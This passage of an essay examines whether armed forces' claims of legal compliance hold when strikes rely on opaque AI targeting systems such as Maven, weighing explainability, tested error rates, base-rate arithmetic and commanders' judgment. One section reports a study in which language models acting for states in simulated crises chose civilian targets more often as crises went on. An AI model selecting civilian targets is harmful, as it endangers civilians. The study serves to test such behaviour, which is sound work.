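These stand-ins make a partial answer possible. A state can keep its reasons from the people it attacks, at least for a while, and still claim legitimacy, because others can examine those reasons with the civilians' interests in mind. The claim is stronger when the stand-ins have different interests from one another, because a lawyer or an investigator can then ask what a hurried crew did not. But this answer works only if the stand-ins can examine the reasons. If classification hides the reasons from the public but a cleared reviewer can still read them, the arrangement is weakened but may survive. It fails if the reasons lie in a model that the analyst, the commander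 and the investigator are equally unable to question, because then neither the civilian nor anyone acting for her has access to them.

The accounts of legitimacy differ on whether a decision is legitimate in that situation. The table covers decisions in which the system's output was decisive, because no independent evidence established the same point, and in which neither the chain of command nor later reviewers could contest that output.

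| Account | What it requires by way of reasons | Effect of an uncontestable basis on legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes (Raz) | Grounds for believing that people act better by following the source than by judging for themselves | Leaves it intact if soldiers can know this in some other way, such as from a track record; defeats it if they cannot and Raz's knowability condition holds |
| Procedure as a hearing (Waldron) | A chance for the affected person to confront the evidence and receive a reasoned reply | Defeats it, although no ordinary airstrike offers such a hearing, with or without AI |
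| Procedure as an honest effort (Estlund) | A competent attempt to find the truth, a reasonable conclusion from the evidence, and room to object where objection is due | Weakens it; defeats it if nobody was in fact checking whether the target was military |
| Obedience as a presumption (Renzo) | Enough access for soldiers to scrutinise an authority whose errors could be grave | Weakens the claim to obedience; cannot affect the victims' right not to be killed |
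| Publicity (Danaher; Beckman and his colleagues; Lazar) | Reasons that the people under the power, or others acting for them, can assess | Defeats it |
| Public acceptance (Abiri) | Reasons, or substitutes for them, that the public finds credible | Weakens it, though people may accept the strike anyway |

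## The view that compliance claims become empty

On one view, a force's claim that it complied with its rules of engagement or with proportionality becomes empty when the attack depended on an AI output that nobody could contest. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?*, an opinion piece from 2026, takes this view, arguing that the laws of war assume an attacker who can state the facts that made him believe a target was military. Without that basis, it argues, the laws become "a structure of legal norms with no enforcement mechanism", and an officer who approves a target nominated by a machine has verified nothing.

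Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A compliance claim asserts that somebody judged, on adequate grounds, that the attack met the rule.
2. People can assess the claim only if they can examine those grounds.
3. When a decision depends on an output that nobody can contest, part of its grounds is hidden.
4. Armed forces make some decisions that depend on such outputs.
5. Therefore, for those decisions, nobody can tell a true compliance claim from a false one.

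Suppose two staffs each bomb a warehouse that their software ranked first. In one case the software had picked up real signs of missile storage, and in the other a bakery's delivery schedule. Both staffs have the same score, the same one-page summary and the same approval log, and their spokespeople issue the same statement. If the argument is right, nobody inside or outside either force can tell the two cases apart.

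Each rival view rejects a different premise. People who think testing is enough deny premise 2, since they would judge the claim by how often the system has been right, without examining the grounds for any single answer. Those who rely on the commander's judgment deny premise 3, because they think the grounds are whatever the commander knew and considered, and so aren't hidden inside the model. Those who rely on procedures deny premise 4, or at least deny that it has to stay true, because they think records, cross-checks and a right to object can allow people to contest outputs that now seem incontestable.

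Premise 4 is partly a question of fact, and recent policy gives it some support. In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, points out that NATO's first AI strategy made explainability a core principle, while the revised strategy kept the principle but set no goals for achieving it. The US-led political declaration on military AI of November 2023 commits states to transparent and auditable methods, data sources and documentation, but does not mention explainability. An auditor could therefore have every document about how a model was built and still not know why it selected a particular building as a target.

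### Duties that depend on foresight

Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, make a more careful legal case. They find no explicit ban on opaque AI in IHL. But they argue that several existing duties depend on people being able to foresee what a weapon will do and to find out afterwards why it did it, and that full opacity undermines both abilities.

Before a state adopts an AI weapon, it needs to establish that the weapon can tell military targets from civilian ones. Test results help, but battlefield inputs may differ from the training data, and nobody can list in advance every situation in which a complex system might fail. Testers who cannot see how the system reaches its answers also struggle to tell whether it has learned the right distinction or one that merely happened to work in the tests.

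Before using the weapon, a commander has to forecast its effects, so he needs some idea of how it will react to a crowd or to an enemy trying to fool it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Kwik and Van Engers report that a main cause was too little effort to find the system's weaknesses during design, so the operators did not know about faults they might have guarded against.

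After an unlawful attack, the state must correct the cause and, for the gravest breaches, prosecute those responsible. It cannot fix the other weapons running the same software unless someone can find the cause. Criminal intent also becomes hard to prove. Kwik and Van Engers draw a comparison with the case of Coscia, a US trader whose program manipulated the market. The court relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for a program that would do this. If he had asked only for profit and the program had discovered the manipulation by itself, that evidence would not have existed. They conclude that opacity could protect users and designers by keeping them ignorant.

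If Kwik and Van Engers are right, a state that uses a fully opaque weapon and announces that it met all its duties has made a false claim, not an empty one, since it could not have met them. In their introduction they call fully opaque AI inconsistent with states' obligations, but in their closing remarks they say only that "an argument could be made" to that effect. They also think a commander probably needs to understand only how inputs affect outputs, which many systems that count as black boxes would allow.

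Their later *Performance or Explainability?* (2023) weighs explanation against accuracy. According to *New publication Performance or explainability?* (2024), a summary from the Asser Institute, a research institute in The Hague, they accept that a model simple enough to explain may also make more errors, and they use existing IHL to derive a guideline for balancing explanation and accuracy. There would be no need for such a balance if every unexplained output ruled out compliance.

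The 2021 article covers physical weapons and expressly leaves out digital decision support, where a person may still catch a mistake. Sullivan argues that the problem also arises with decision support. US naval doctrine tells combatants to make an "honest determination", based on all the relevant facts available, of whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities. An officer can hardly do that if he does not know which facts the system used. He also cannot easily verify a target without knowing what information led the system to nominate it or how much weight the system gave that information.

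### Judgment as argument, and judgment as arithmetic

Taylor Woodcock, a legal scholar, reaches a similar worry from a different starting point. The Asser Institute's *New publication The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023) reports her conclusion that these systems cannot currently make the contextual and value-laden judgments that proportionality requires. Woodcock treats law as a practice in which commanders and lawyers make claims about what a rule requires in a particular case, and others accept or reject those claims by shared standards of good argument. On this account, somebody has to be able to argue for the conclusion that "the harm was not excessive".

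Woodcock distinguishes systems that recommend from systems that inform. A recommending system would advise the commander that an attack is proportionate, and she considers such a system unfit for that purpose. It would assess the attack by its resemblance to cases in the training data, but the commander must judge this attack in its own circumstances. It would also have to compare civilian deaths with military advantage, which have no common unit, and it cannot appreciate the value of a life. Very little of this objection depends on opacity, because it would still apply to a recommending system whose outputs were fully explained.

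An informing system reports something the commander needs to know, such as how many civilians are in an area. He still weighs the information himself, but the system's selection affects what he weighs. Woodcock thinks opacity matters for these systems. She wants a basic understanding of how the system works, an explanation of why it produced this output, and a justification of how people used it, but she does not demand a complete technical explanation.

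Woodcock also sees a problem with the reasonable commander standard. If nobody could have explained an output, the explanation may not count as reasonably available information, and the commander is not at fault for lacking it. Compliance could then be easier to defend with an opaque system than with a transparent one. A lawyer could answer that a reasonable commander might have refused to rely on such a system, but that moves the argument from the strike to the decision to use the software, which somebody else may have made years earlier.

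Jessica Dorsey, another legal scholar, thinks the main danger is the habit of turning legal judgments into numbers. In *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), she warns of decisions that are "algorithmically justified" but do not comply with the law. Her longer article, *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), traces the habit of quantifying to the Vietnam War, when US forces measured progress by scoring hamlets on factors such as enemy presence and government control. Subjective reporting and manipulated data made the scores unreliable.

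Dorsey's clearest example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which US forces used to set how many expected civilian deaths a commander could accept in a planned strike without approval from above. The Pentagon had dropped it from its doctrine by 2018. It was never meant as a legal test, but Dorsey fears that such figures influence what people think the law allows. With a cut-off of ten, for instance, a strike expected to kill eight may start to look acceptable before anyone has asked what it would achieve.

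The cut-off was transparent to the officers who used it. Dorsey's argument therefore shows that a claim can also lose its force when its words change meaning. If a staff comes to treat "positively identified" as "scored above 80", its claims will be easy to check and usually true, but they will no longer report reasonable certainty. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) recounts a disputed report by +972 Magazine about an Israeli system called Lavender. According to the magazine, Lavender rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 and proposed anyone above a threshold as a target, and an operator then checked only that the person was male. Wolf takes no position on whether this happened, but if it did, identification had come to mean little more than a rating above the threshold and a check of the person's sex.

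It is less certain how often software has this effect on commanders. Some of Dorsey's evidence comes from other fields. In one study, for example, doctors became worse at detecting cancer after using AI support. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* describes much the same trend more favourably, as AI making vague parts of targeting law more objective. A number gives critics something definite to check, which the word "excessive" does not, but showing that a score passed a threshold is useful only if the threshold is a good substitute for the rule. Someone still has to argue in words that it is.

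### A man with a score of 0.87

In an invented case, a drone follows a man on a motorcycle through a town. The system gives a confidence score of 0.87 that he is a fighter in an armed group, and there is no other evidence about him. The rules of engagement require positive identification, which the ICRC's *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024) describes as one of the precautions necessary in any attack. The commander approves the strike, and a spokesman later says that the force had positively identified him as a fighter.

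Wolf divides AI-assisted verification into stages, and a legal adviser could raise different objections at each. First, someone decides that members of a group are lawful targets. The adviser can dispute that decision under the law and the rules of engagement, for example by asking whether it includes the group's cooks. Someone then decides to sort people with software and chooses which features it will use, perhaps phone contacts, routes and visits to certain addresses. If the developers recorded these choices, the adviser can object that a man who repairs phones for fighters will share many of their contacts.

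At the classification stage, the software turned this man's data into a score of 0.87, and she can contest little of that. She may know every feature that went in but not which ones raised his score. She can question more at the last stage, when somebody matched the scored record to the man on the motorcycle. For example, she can ask when his phone was last located there and whether his brother sometimes carries it.

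The adviser can also ask what 0.87 means. Suppose the developers tested the system on a group in which half the people were fighters, and 87 per cent of those who scored 0.87 were fighters. In the town, only one man in 50 is a fighter. If fighters and civilians there produce the same patterns of scores as in the tests, and there is no other evidence about this man, the odds that he is a fighter are (0.87 ÷ 0.13) × (1 ÷ 49), or about 0.14 to 1, which is a probability of 12 per cent. She can make this objection without seeing inside the model, but only if someone tells her how the tests were set up.

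Much of the claim is therefore open to dispute. But suppose the developers have corrected for the number of fighters in the town, and the adviser says that the man repairs phones. Nobody can tell her whether the model has already allowed for innocent contacts of that kind. Her objection adds nothing if it has, but may be decisive if it hasn't. The commander could hold fire out of caution, but neither of them would know whether the score was wrong.

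### Three civilians and a high-value target

In a second invented case, an armed group assembles drones in a building beside a market. The system estimates that three civilians will be inside and ranks the building as a high-value target. The commander approves an attack, and the attacking force later claims that the expected harm was not excessive, which is a claim with more parts than the one in the first case.

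| Part of the claim | What the adviser could dispute | What she could not |
|---|---|---|
| The building is a military objective | The reports and images that show drone assembly | Nothing important, if this evidence is independent of the system |
| About three civilians will be inside | Whether three fits recent footage, the hour and other reports | How the system arrived at three, or whom it missed |
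| The bomb will do limited damage nearby | The weapon data and building types on the worksheet | Very little, if the calculation follows a known formula |
| The attack offers a concrete and direct advantage | Whether a high ranking shows any such advantage | Why the system ranked the building so high |
| The harm is not excessive | The commander's weighing and his reasons for it | Nothing, unless a system supplied the verdict |

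The figure of three could be too low if the system counts phones, because it will miss small children. If three is an average, the building may hold three people every night, or it may be empty on nine nights out of ten and hold 30 people on the tenth. A commander might accept the first risk and refuse the second.

The ranking has a different weakness because it compares the building with other targets, while the law requires an assessment of what destroying it would achieve. Sullivan notes that military advantage changes constantly as the fighting and the plans change, and he cites Germany's position that nobody can assess it by abstract calculation. The ranking may reflect last month's plan. It may also have been lowered already because of nearby civilians, in which case a commander who weighs the three civilians against it counts them twice. The adviser can raise both possibilities but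 cannot find out whether either is true.

She can still argue about the final weighing, because the system only informed the commander. If it had recommended the attack as proportionate and he had simply agreed, he would have had no reasons of his own for her to challenge. She can also avoid relying on the hidden estimate by asking whether he would approve the attack with ten civilians inside. If he would, and can defend it, the claim does not depend on the exact figure. But if he would refuse at five, the figure matters, and the staff needs another way to find out who is in the building.

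### The secret informant

One possible objection is that if hidden grounds make a compliance claim empty, many ordinary claims from earlier wars were empty too. Armed forces attacked buildings on the word of informants long before they had machine learning, and a commander might not know an informant's name or motives.

Secrecy differs from technical complexity because people with the right access can still examine what is secret. An informant's handler knows who he is and can ask whether he saw the missile parts himself, who else was there, and whether he owes the warehouse owner money. A reviewer with the right clearance can read the file and question the handler. In what Sullivan calls cognitive mismatch, a model works so differently from human thought that further expertise does not make it intelligible. The informant also gives details that can be checked, which a score of 0.87 does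 not. If he says that the crates are in the north bay, an operator can check with a drone.

Sometimes no one can be questioned about a tip, because an allied intelligence service passed it on without revealing its source or because the informant is dead. The argument rightly applies in such cases. A claim that rests only on such a tip is no better supported than one that rests only on an unexplained score, even if relying on such tips is a long-standing practice.

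In other respects, the comparison counts against the argument. Human judgment is unreliable, and an informant who clearly explains how he knows something may still be mistaken or lying. The best reason to doubt premise 2 is that engineers can run the same model on thousands of past cases with known answers and count its mistakes, which they cannot do with an informant.

### Meaningless, unsupported or false

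The word "empty" can mean two things here. The strong thesis is that a compliance claim resting on an uncontestable output is meaningless, and so neither true nor false. The weaker thesis is that the claim has a clear meaning, but the people who hear it have no good reason to believe it.

The numbered premises support only the weaker thesis. Their conclusion is that nobody can tell a true claim from a false one, which presupposes that the claim is one or the other. The strong thesis needs a further premise, that a statement nobody can check has no meaning. The logical positivists of the early twentieth century held something like this about statements of fact, but they usually required only that a check be possible in principle. Somebody might one day find the armed group's membership list and learn whether the man on the motorcycle was on it. It is harder to discover whether the staff had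 adequate grounds, but that still depends on what they knew that day and how the software worked.

The strong thesis would also weaken the critics' case. People who accuse a force of covering up an unlawful strike usually mean that its claim of compliance is false, and a meaningless claim cannot be false. If a commander signed the approval without forming any judgment, premise 1 is enough to show the fault, because the claim asserted that somebody had made a judgment when nobody had.

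Woodcock's account gives the strong thesis better support. If a compliance claim is part of an argument, then whoever makes it also promises to give reasons when asked. A spokesman cannot keep that promise if his force never had access to the reasons. But people understand promises that the speaker cannot keep, and they understand this claim too. The change of meaning that worries Dorsey comes closer to emptiness, but it narrows the meaning of the words without removing it. Norms without an enforcement mechanism are not empty either, because soldiers can still learn from them what they must not do.

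The argument therefore shows at most that the claim is unsupported, and only where the output was decisive and the premises hold. That is still a serious charge, because anyone who makes such a claim implies that they have support for it. Positive identification requires reasonable certainty, and a person's certainty is reasonable only if he has grounds for it. A journalist who cannot see the grounds for the strike on the motorcyclist does not know whether the force positively identified him. But if the commander had only a score that he had no reason to trust, then the force had not positively identified the man, even if he was a fighter, and the spokesman's claim was false.

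## The view that tested reliability is enough

The commander who approved the strike on the motorcyclist had no reason to trust the system's score of 0.87. Some philosophers and military researchers would say that a good test record would have provided one. If careful testing has shown that a system is seldom wrong, they see little need for its users to know how it reached a particular answer, because a low error rate, rather than an explanation, protects civilians. Like Raz's account of authority, this view judges a source by how well people do when they follow it.

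### Instruments, dogs and people

Soldiers have always relied on things they cannot question. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) starts with weapons that have been in service for decades. Anti-radiation missiles home in on the radio signals of radar stations, and the guns that defend ships against missiles identify a threat mainly by its speed and heading. Crews need to know when such weapons work and when they fail, which they learn in training, but nobody expects them to know the design as well.

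An engineer could still explain these weapons, so Wood's better comparison is with a combat assault dog, whose mind no one can inspect. The dog is safe to use because it has been trained for a long time and its handler can tell when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist may understand more about why dogs act as they do but still predict this dog less well than its handler. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, and each calls for a different response. He could write down that one kind is faster and more frantic, but a stranger would not know what to compare it with.

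Wood adds that humans are opaque too, even to themselves. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair on the far right. When asked why, none mentioned the pair's position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them. A commander who gives fluent reasons for believing that a warehouse is a depot may likewise have thought of them after forming the belief. If people often fail to report what really moved them, it seems unfair to reject software for the same failing.

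This comparison weakens the demand for reasons less than it seems to. Others can check a commander's stated reason even if it did not cause his belief, just as they could check the informant's claim about crates in the north bay. A score alone gives them no such claim to check.

Explanations can also do harm. Wood describes an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which an image classifier examined a photograph of a husky. A heatmap of the parts of the image that counted as evidence for a husky looked almost the same as a heatmap of the evidence for a flute. An operator who saw only the husky heatmap would probably have found it reassuring. Fuller explanations take longer to read, and a crew in combat may not have the time. Wood also fears that commanders will treat "explainable" as a formal requirement to meet, and hand a system to people who have never learned its quirks.

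Wood's example of a failure without AI opacity is the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. He blames overconfidence in the ship's Aegis combat system, a poor interface and bad communication. The US Navy's investigation found that the system had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending. Better explanations might not have helped, but a test of Aegis alone would also have missed the problem, because the crew's reports were wrong even though the system's data was correct. An error rate is informative about a strike only if the testers measured the people and the software working together.

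Rejecting a good system also causes harm. *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military* (2023) argues that debate about responsible AI should consider how AI could improve military decisions, and should weigh human weaknesses alongside those of machines. Suppose, with invented figures, that in a campaign of 1,000 strikes a staff would attack 80 wrong buildings without the software and 40 with it. A commander who gives up the software because nobody can explain it accepts 40 more wrong attacks, and the people in those buildings would have a serious complaint against him.

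Wood's position is more cautious than the view that reliability is enough. He thinks explanations are valuable to the engineers who build a system and to those who investigate its failures. He writes mainly about weapons in use, and he assumes that armed forces act in good faith and set their systems to avoid false alarms, even though the systems will then miss more real targets. He links this setting to the duty to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. A force short of targets might choose a different setting, which would change the model's error rate.

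### Trained judgment and limits on use

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) add that a commander should prefer people or transparent software unless an opaque system would clearly be an improvement, and that she should be able to recognise when it would be.

They treat judgment as a resource that runs down with fatigue, stress and repeated decisions. They imagine a commander who watches an enemy massing aircraft and ground units. She can handle this threat herself, but she expects to start making bad decisions if the enemy opens another front. If neither her subordinates nor transparent software can relieve her, she may hand some work to an opaque system. She could let it sort surveillance data, launch interceptors when preset conditions are met, or run the whole targeting process, but only against incoming missiles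 and drones.

Wood and Rebera hold that the less a commander understands the system, the tighter its limits should be in area, time and type of target. If she lacks even a minimal understanding, she should not use it at all. Her superiors should withhold it from commanders who lack the honesty or experience to recognise their own limits. Wood and Rebera present these measures as one layer of protection, alongside technical safeguards and institutional rules.

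These limits would make errors much less likely to kill civilians, since a system confined to incoming missiles will rarely encounter a civilian building. The appeal to intuition is less convincing. A dog's owner finds out within a minute whether there was food behind the bush, and after a few hundred walks he has learned what the sniffing means. But an analyst who passes on a flagged name may never learn who the man was. Without that feedback, long experience with a system can make her more confident but no more accurate.

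The system may also change before she gets to know it. Wood and Rebera acknowledge that developers sometimes retrain a model within weeks, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version. During 2026, the Pentagon replaced Claude as the language model behind Maven. Someone who had learned to sense when Claude's summaries were unreliable would have had to learn this again for the new model, even though the system was still called Maven.

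Wood and Rebera suggest picturing a person's judgment as a meter that runs down from 100 to 0. Someone who delegated only when necessary should finish the day close to 0, since otherwise she could have done the work herself. So the person supervising an opaque system will often have very little judgment left. Wood and Rebera can fairly reply that she would be in a worse state without the system. But in that case civilians depend mostly on limits that somebody set earlier, when rested, and much less on her ability to sense, at the end of the day, that an output is wrong.

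In their example of a human catching an error, a security system flags an unarmed man as a threat, and a person watches the video, sees no weapon and lets him go. This error is easier to catch than most because the video shows whether the man is armed. A video would not show whether the motorcyclist's phone contacts were comrades or customers.

### Ten thousand people in a town

Whether tested reliability is enough depends largely on what the error rate measures. In a hypothetical case, a force uses a classifier that flags 90 per cent of fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilians on a town of 10,000 people.

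If 2 per cent of the town's 10,000 people are fighters, the town has 200 fighters and 9,800 civilians. The classifier flags 180 of the fighters (0.90 × 200) and 490 of the civilians (0.05 × 9,800), so 73 per cent of the 670 people it flags are civilians.

In a town where 20 per cent are fighters, the same classifier flags 1,800 fighters and 400 civilians, so 82 per cent of the people it flags are fighters.

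| | 2% are fighters | 20% are fighters |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 180 of 200 | 1,800 of 2,000 |
| Civilians flagged | 490 of 9,800 | 400 of 8,000 |
| Share of flagged people who are fighters | 27% | 82% |
| Share of all 10,000 people classified correctly | 95% | 94% |

A contractor would most like to advertise the figure in the last row, yet it is slightly better in the town where most of the flags are wrong. The classifier scores well there mainly because it leaves thousands of civilians unflagged. For nine in ten flagged people in that town to be fighters, it could flag only about 20 civilians, a false-alarm rate of 0.2 per cent instead of 5.

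An advocate of reliability can answer that a sensible force would use a single flag only to decide whom to look at more closely, not to strike, so the error rate of the whole process is what matters. This is a good answer. Suppose a second check has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently. Of the 670 flagged people, it would pass 162 fighters and about 25 civilians, so 87 per cent of those still flagged would be fighters. The two checks together would miss 38 of the 200 fighters, but the second would clear about 465 of the 490 wrongly flagged civilians.

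The improvement depends on the two checks being independent. If the second check is an analyst looking at the same phone records, she may be misled by the same innocent contacts. In the extreme case, she makes exactly the same mistakes and all 490 civilians stay on the list. Anyone assessing the process therefore needs to know what evidence each stage used, which a single overall percentage does not show.

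Measuring false alarms is also difficult in practice because testers need people whose true status they know. An army may have reliable records on prisoners and its own informants, but those people are not a representative sample of a town. If testers count a flagged man as a fighter because a strike killed him and nobody objected, they are using the system's own output as proof that it was right.

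### One man and the average

If a commander in the second town treated 82 per cent as good enough and attacked all 2,200 flagged people, he would expect to kill 400 civilians, without knowing which they were. A policy with a better average might be preferable to its alternatives and still not permit him to kill any particular person on the list. The duties to verify the target and to presume civilian status in case of doubt, neither of which sets a numerical threshold, still apply to each person.

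The advocate can object that all evidence depends on the general reliability of its source. A commander who trusts an informant, for example, relies in the end on how often such informants are right. Demanding certainty about the individual would prohibit almost every strike, and the law requires only what is feasible and reasonable.

An accurate average can still be the wrong figure for a particular man. Suppose that 300 of the civilians in the first town repair phones or drive taxis, and so have fighters among their customers. The classifier flags 240 of them, or 80 per cent, but only 250 of the other 9,500 civilians, or under 3 per cent. The total is still 490 and the average false-alarm rate is still 5 per cent. Once someone knows that the motorcyclist repairs phones, they can learn almost nothing about him from the 5 per cent figure.

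A tester would discover this if she thought to examine phone repairers separately. But she cannot examine every group, and she is much more likely to pick the right one if she knows the classifier depends heavily on phone contacts. So explanations can improve the testing that was meant to replace them. This agrees with Wood's view that explanations belong with the designers, but the legal adviser also needs them to find out how badly the average fits a man who repairs phones.

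A tested error rate can therefore be one good reason to believe that a man is a fighter, just as a laboratory's error rate is a reason to believe a blood test. But a doctor who knows that the patient recently took a drug that interferes with the test will not rely on the error rate alone. In targeting, the difficulty is finding out which facts about the man would make the system's output unreliable in the same way.

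### No answer key for excessive harm

A system can also be reliable at the wrong task. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, distinguishes trust in a system's performance from moral trust, following the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman. A system might consistently find enemy vehicles and guide weapons into them while taking no account of nearby civilians. Another might hit its targets less reliably because its designers made it hold back when civilians were close. The first system would score higher on a test that counted only hits.

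Tests could also cover proportionality, but probably only in part. Investigators can sometimes find out how many civilians were in a building and, after enough cases, say how far off the software's estimates tend to be. To count errors about whether harm was excessive, however, testers need cases in which they already know the right answer, and it is doubtful that anyone can supply them.

De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, tried to find out whether experts could. They ran an experiment on how dependably people apply the proportionality rule. The sample, as an article from CFHU, the Canadian Friends of the Hebrew University, describes it, consisted of:

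- 289 academics from 11 countries who specialised in law or in the morality of war
- 234 military officers from the United States and Israel
- 960 US citizens

Each participant read two wartime scenarios, one of them about bombing an enemy headquarters, and answered questions about how much harm to civilians would be legitimate. The experts' answers did not converge to a degree the researchers considered reasonable. Among both academics and officers, the level of agreement within the American group differed greatly from that within the non-American group. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did.

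Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, explained that converting a target's value into a permitted number of deaths would require multiplying it by some number, and "nobody can actually say what this number should be". The researchers had hoped that experts would converge on one.

The experiment is limited evidence about real commanders, because a short scenario leaves out most of what a staff would know, and a staff discusses its decisions. People who disagree about a number may also still agree about extreme cases. Hardly anyone would think one civilian death excessive for destroying a headquarters that was directing a major offensive, or 500 deaths acceptable for killing a single rifleman. The disagreement matters most between those extremes, where commanders need guidance from the rule.

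So nobody can state an error rate for "excessive" across that middle range. A developer could use a panel's average answer as the answer key, but the panel's nationality would affect the result. She could use past approvals by senior officers, but the system would then learn what officers approve. Software would probably be more consistent than the experts, since a developer can make it give the same answer to the same facts every time. But that consistency would not make its answers correct if the developer chose the standard arbitrarily.

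The disagreement supports part of the reliability argument, because it weakens any confident claim that human experts already apply the rule well. But it also removes the measure that someone would need to show that software does better, whether the software replaces the experts or guides them.

*In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the experiment, doubts that experts can give practical guidance on the proportionality rule and suggests approaching the subject through virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. Wood and Rebera take a similar approach to opaque systems. This approach may help a commander, but testers cannot use it to measure a machine's error rate. Quillette's *Israel Gaza and Proportionality* (2023), an opinion piece, would put a duty to make substantial efforts to minimise civilian casualties ahead of proportionality. Testers could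 check parts of that duty, such as whether a smaller bomb would have been enough. But the duty does not cover every case the proportionality rule does, because an attack on a trivial target may kill too many people even if there is no less harmful way to attack it.

Testing can still catch clear violations. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three general-purpose language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, act for states in 90 simulated crises. He counted attacks on civilian objects and measured how much civilian harm the models would accept. He did not score their decisions as right or wrong, since he thinks strategy rarely has a single right answer. All three models chose civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90.

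Companies have since replaced these models with much more capable ones, and Drinkall used public versions with no military adaptation, so his figures are weak evidence about what the Pentagon uses now. A more useful result for designing tests is that the average harm score of the attacks the models selected rose from 16.5 early in a simulation to 27.7 late in it. Testers who asked each model a single question at the start would have missed this increase.

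### What is known about Maven's accuracy

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven are old. Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven's rate was about 60 per cent, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Computer vision has improved a great deal since, but CSIS's account of the newer system gives no updated accuracy figures.

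A single number is also a limited measure of reliability. These figures give the share of tanks that people or software recognised, but not how often either mistook a tractor for a tank. Because recognition dropped in snow, the error rate in one month's fighting might be a poor guide to the next month's.

A test proposed in the United States would apply the reliability view by requiring that a system's error rate be no higher than that of trained operators. On the 2024 figures, Maven would have failed this test for tanks. The test is attractive partly because someone would have to measure how often the operators are wrong, which is worth knowing even if no one buys the software. It also doesn't require a machine to be flawless when the people it would assist are far from perfect.

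Whether such a test protected civilians would depend on how officials ran it. A system that misses many tanks but seldom flags a tractor could make as many errors in total as one that misses few tanks but often flags tractors, and the second is far more dangerous to farmers. So the test would have to count false alarms separately. It would also have to compare operators and software on the same cases, in conditions like those of the war, and give the operators as much time as they would want in a real case. Rushing them artificially would make the software look better by comparison.

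Even a fair comparison of error rates does not account for volume. Suppose operators propose 10 targets a day and get 5 per cent wrong, which is one wrong target every two days. Software that proposes 100 a day and gets 4 per cent wrong passes the test but produces four wrong targets a day. If the force attacks every proposed target, it makes eight times as many mistakes as before, despite the lower error rate. Some of the additional strikes may shorten the war and save lives, but the test cannot show that. Whether later checks would catch the additional mistakes depends on how many people are available to do them.

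A strike in Syria illustrates another gap between a correct output and a justified attack. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-recording group Airwars, reports that Maven detected a vehicle the American observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. Its account of this episode draws on Manson's book. Barakat, who survived the attack, said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

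If Barakat's account is right, this would still count as a success in a test of vehicle detection, because the software found a vehicle that people had not. The deadly mistake was about who was inside, which the detection did not settle. During a raid, a commander could easily take a sudden alert about a moving vehicle for a warning of a threat. To learn how dangerous that is, testers would have to follow cases from the alert to the decision to fire.

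Shabibi writes mainly about Somalia, where US special forces began using Maven at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Its models had trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led the project's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars of the time. Shabibi found that civilian harm rose as the military introduced Maven, and found no evidence that the system reduced it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, the version in the American news outlet The Intercept, adds that there is no evidence Maven made targeting more accurate, despite its advocates' claims.

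The rise does not show that Maven caused the deaths. In March 2017, nine months before the system arrived, President Trump loosened the limits on US strikes in parts of Somalia, and strikes increased that year and in each of the next two. More strikes would probably kill more civilians even if each one were as accurate as before, and looser rules could make each one more dangerous. To separate these causes, a researcher would want to compare strikes that used Maven with similar ones that did not. According to Shabibi, the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that used its algorithms is still classified. Without a strike-by-strike record for Somalia, nobody outside the government can make the comparison there either.

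The same gap leaves the advocates without public evidence for their claim. They ask people to accept a good error rate in place of reasons, but even a survivor or a legislator willing to do so has no error rate to look at. The Pentagon could publish rates for broad classes of target without revealing how the models work or where it got its intelligence. It would have to be careful about disclosing weaknesses that an enemy could exploit, such as the trouble with snow, but a cleared reviewer could see those in full. Until someone independent can check the tests, people have to take the system's reliability on trust, as they do other claims of compliance.

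## The view that the commander's own judgment is enough

Governments defend AI-assisted strikes by saying that a person decides, and seldom cite error rates. On this view, the software informs a commander, who weighs its output against everything else he knows and answers for the result. Anyone can contest the decision by disputing his reasons, which he can state even if nobody understands the model.

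### What officials say

Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." A Pentagon official added that operators and their superiors, not the software, are responsible for using AI lawfully. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify what level is appropriate.

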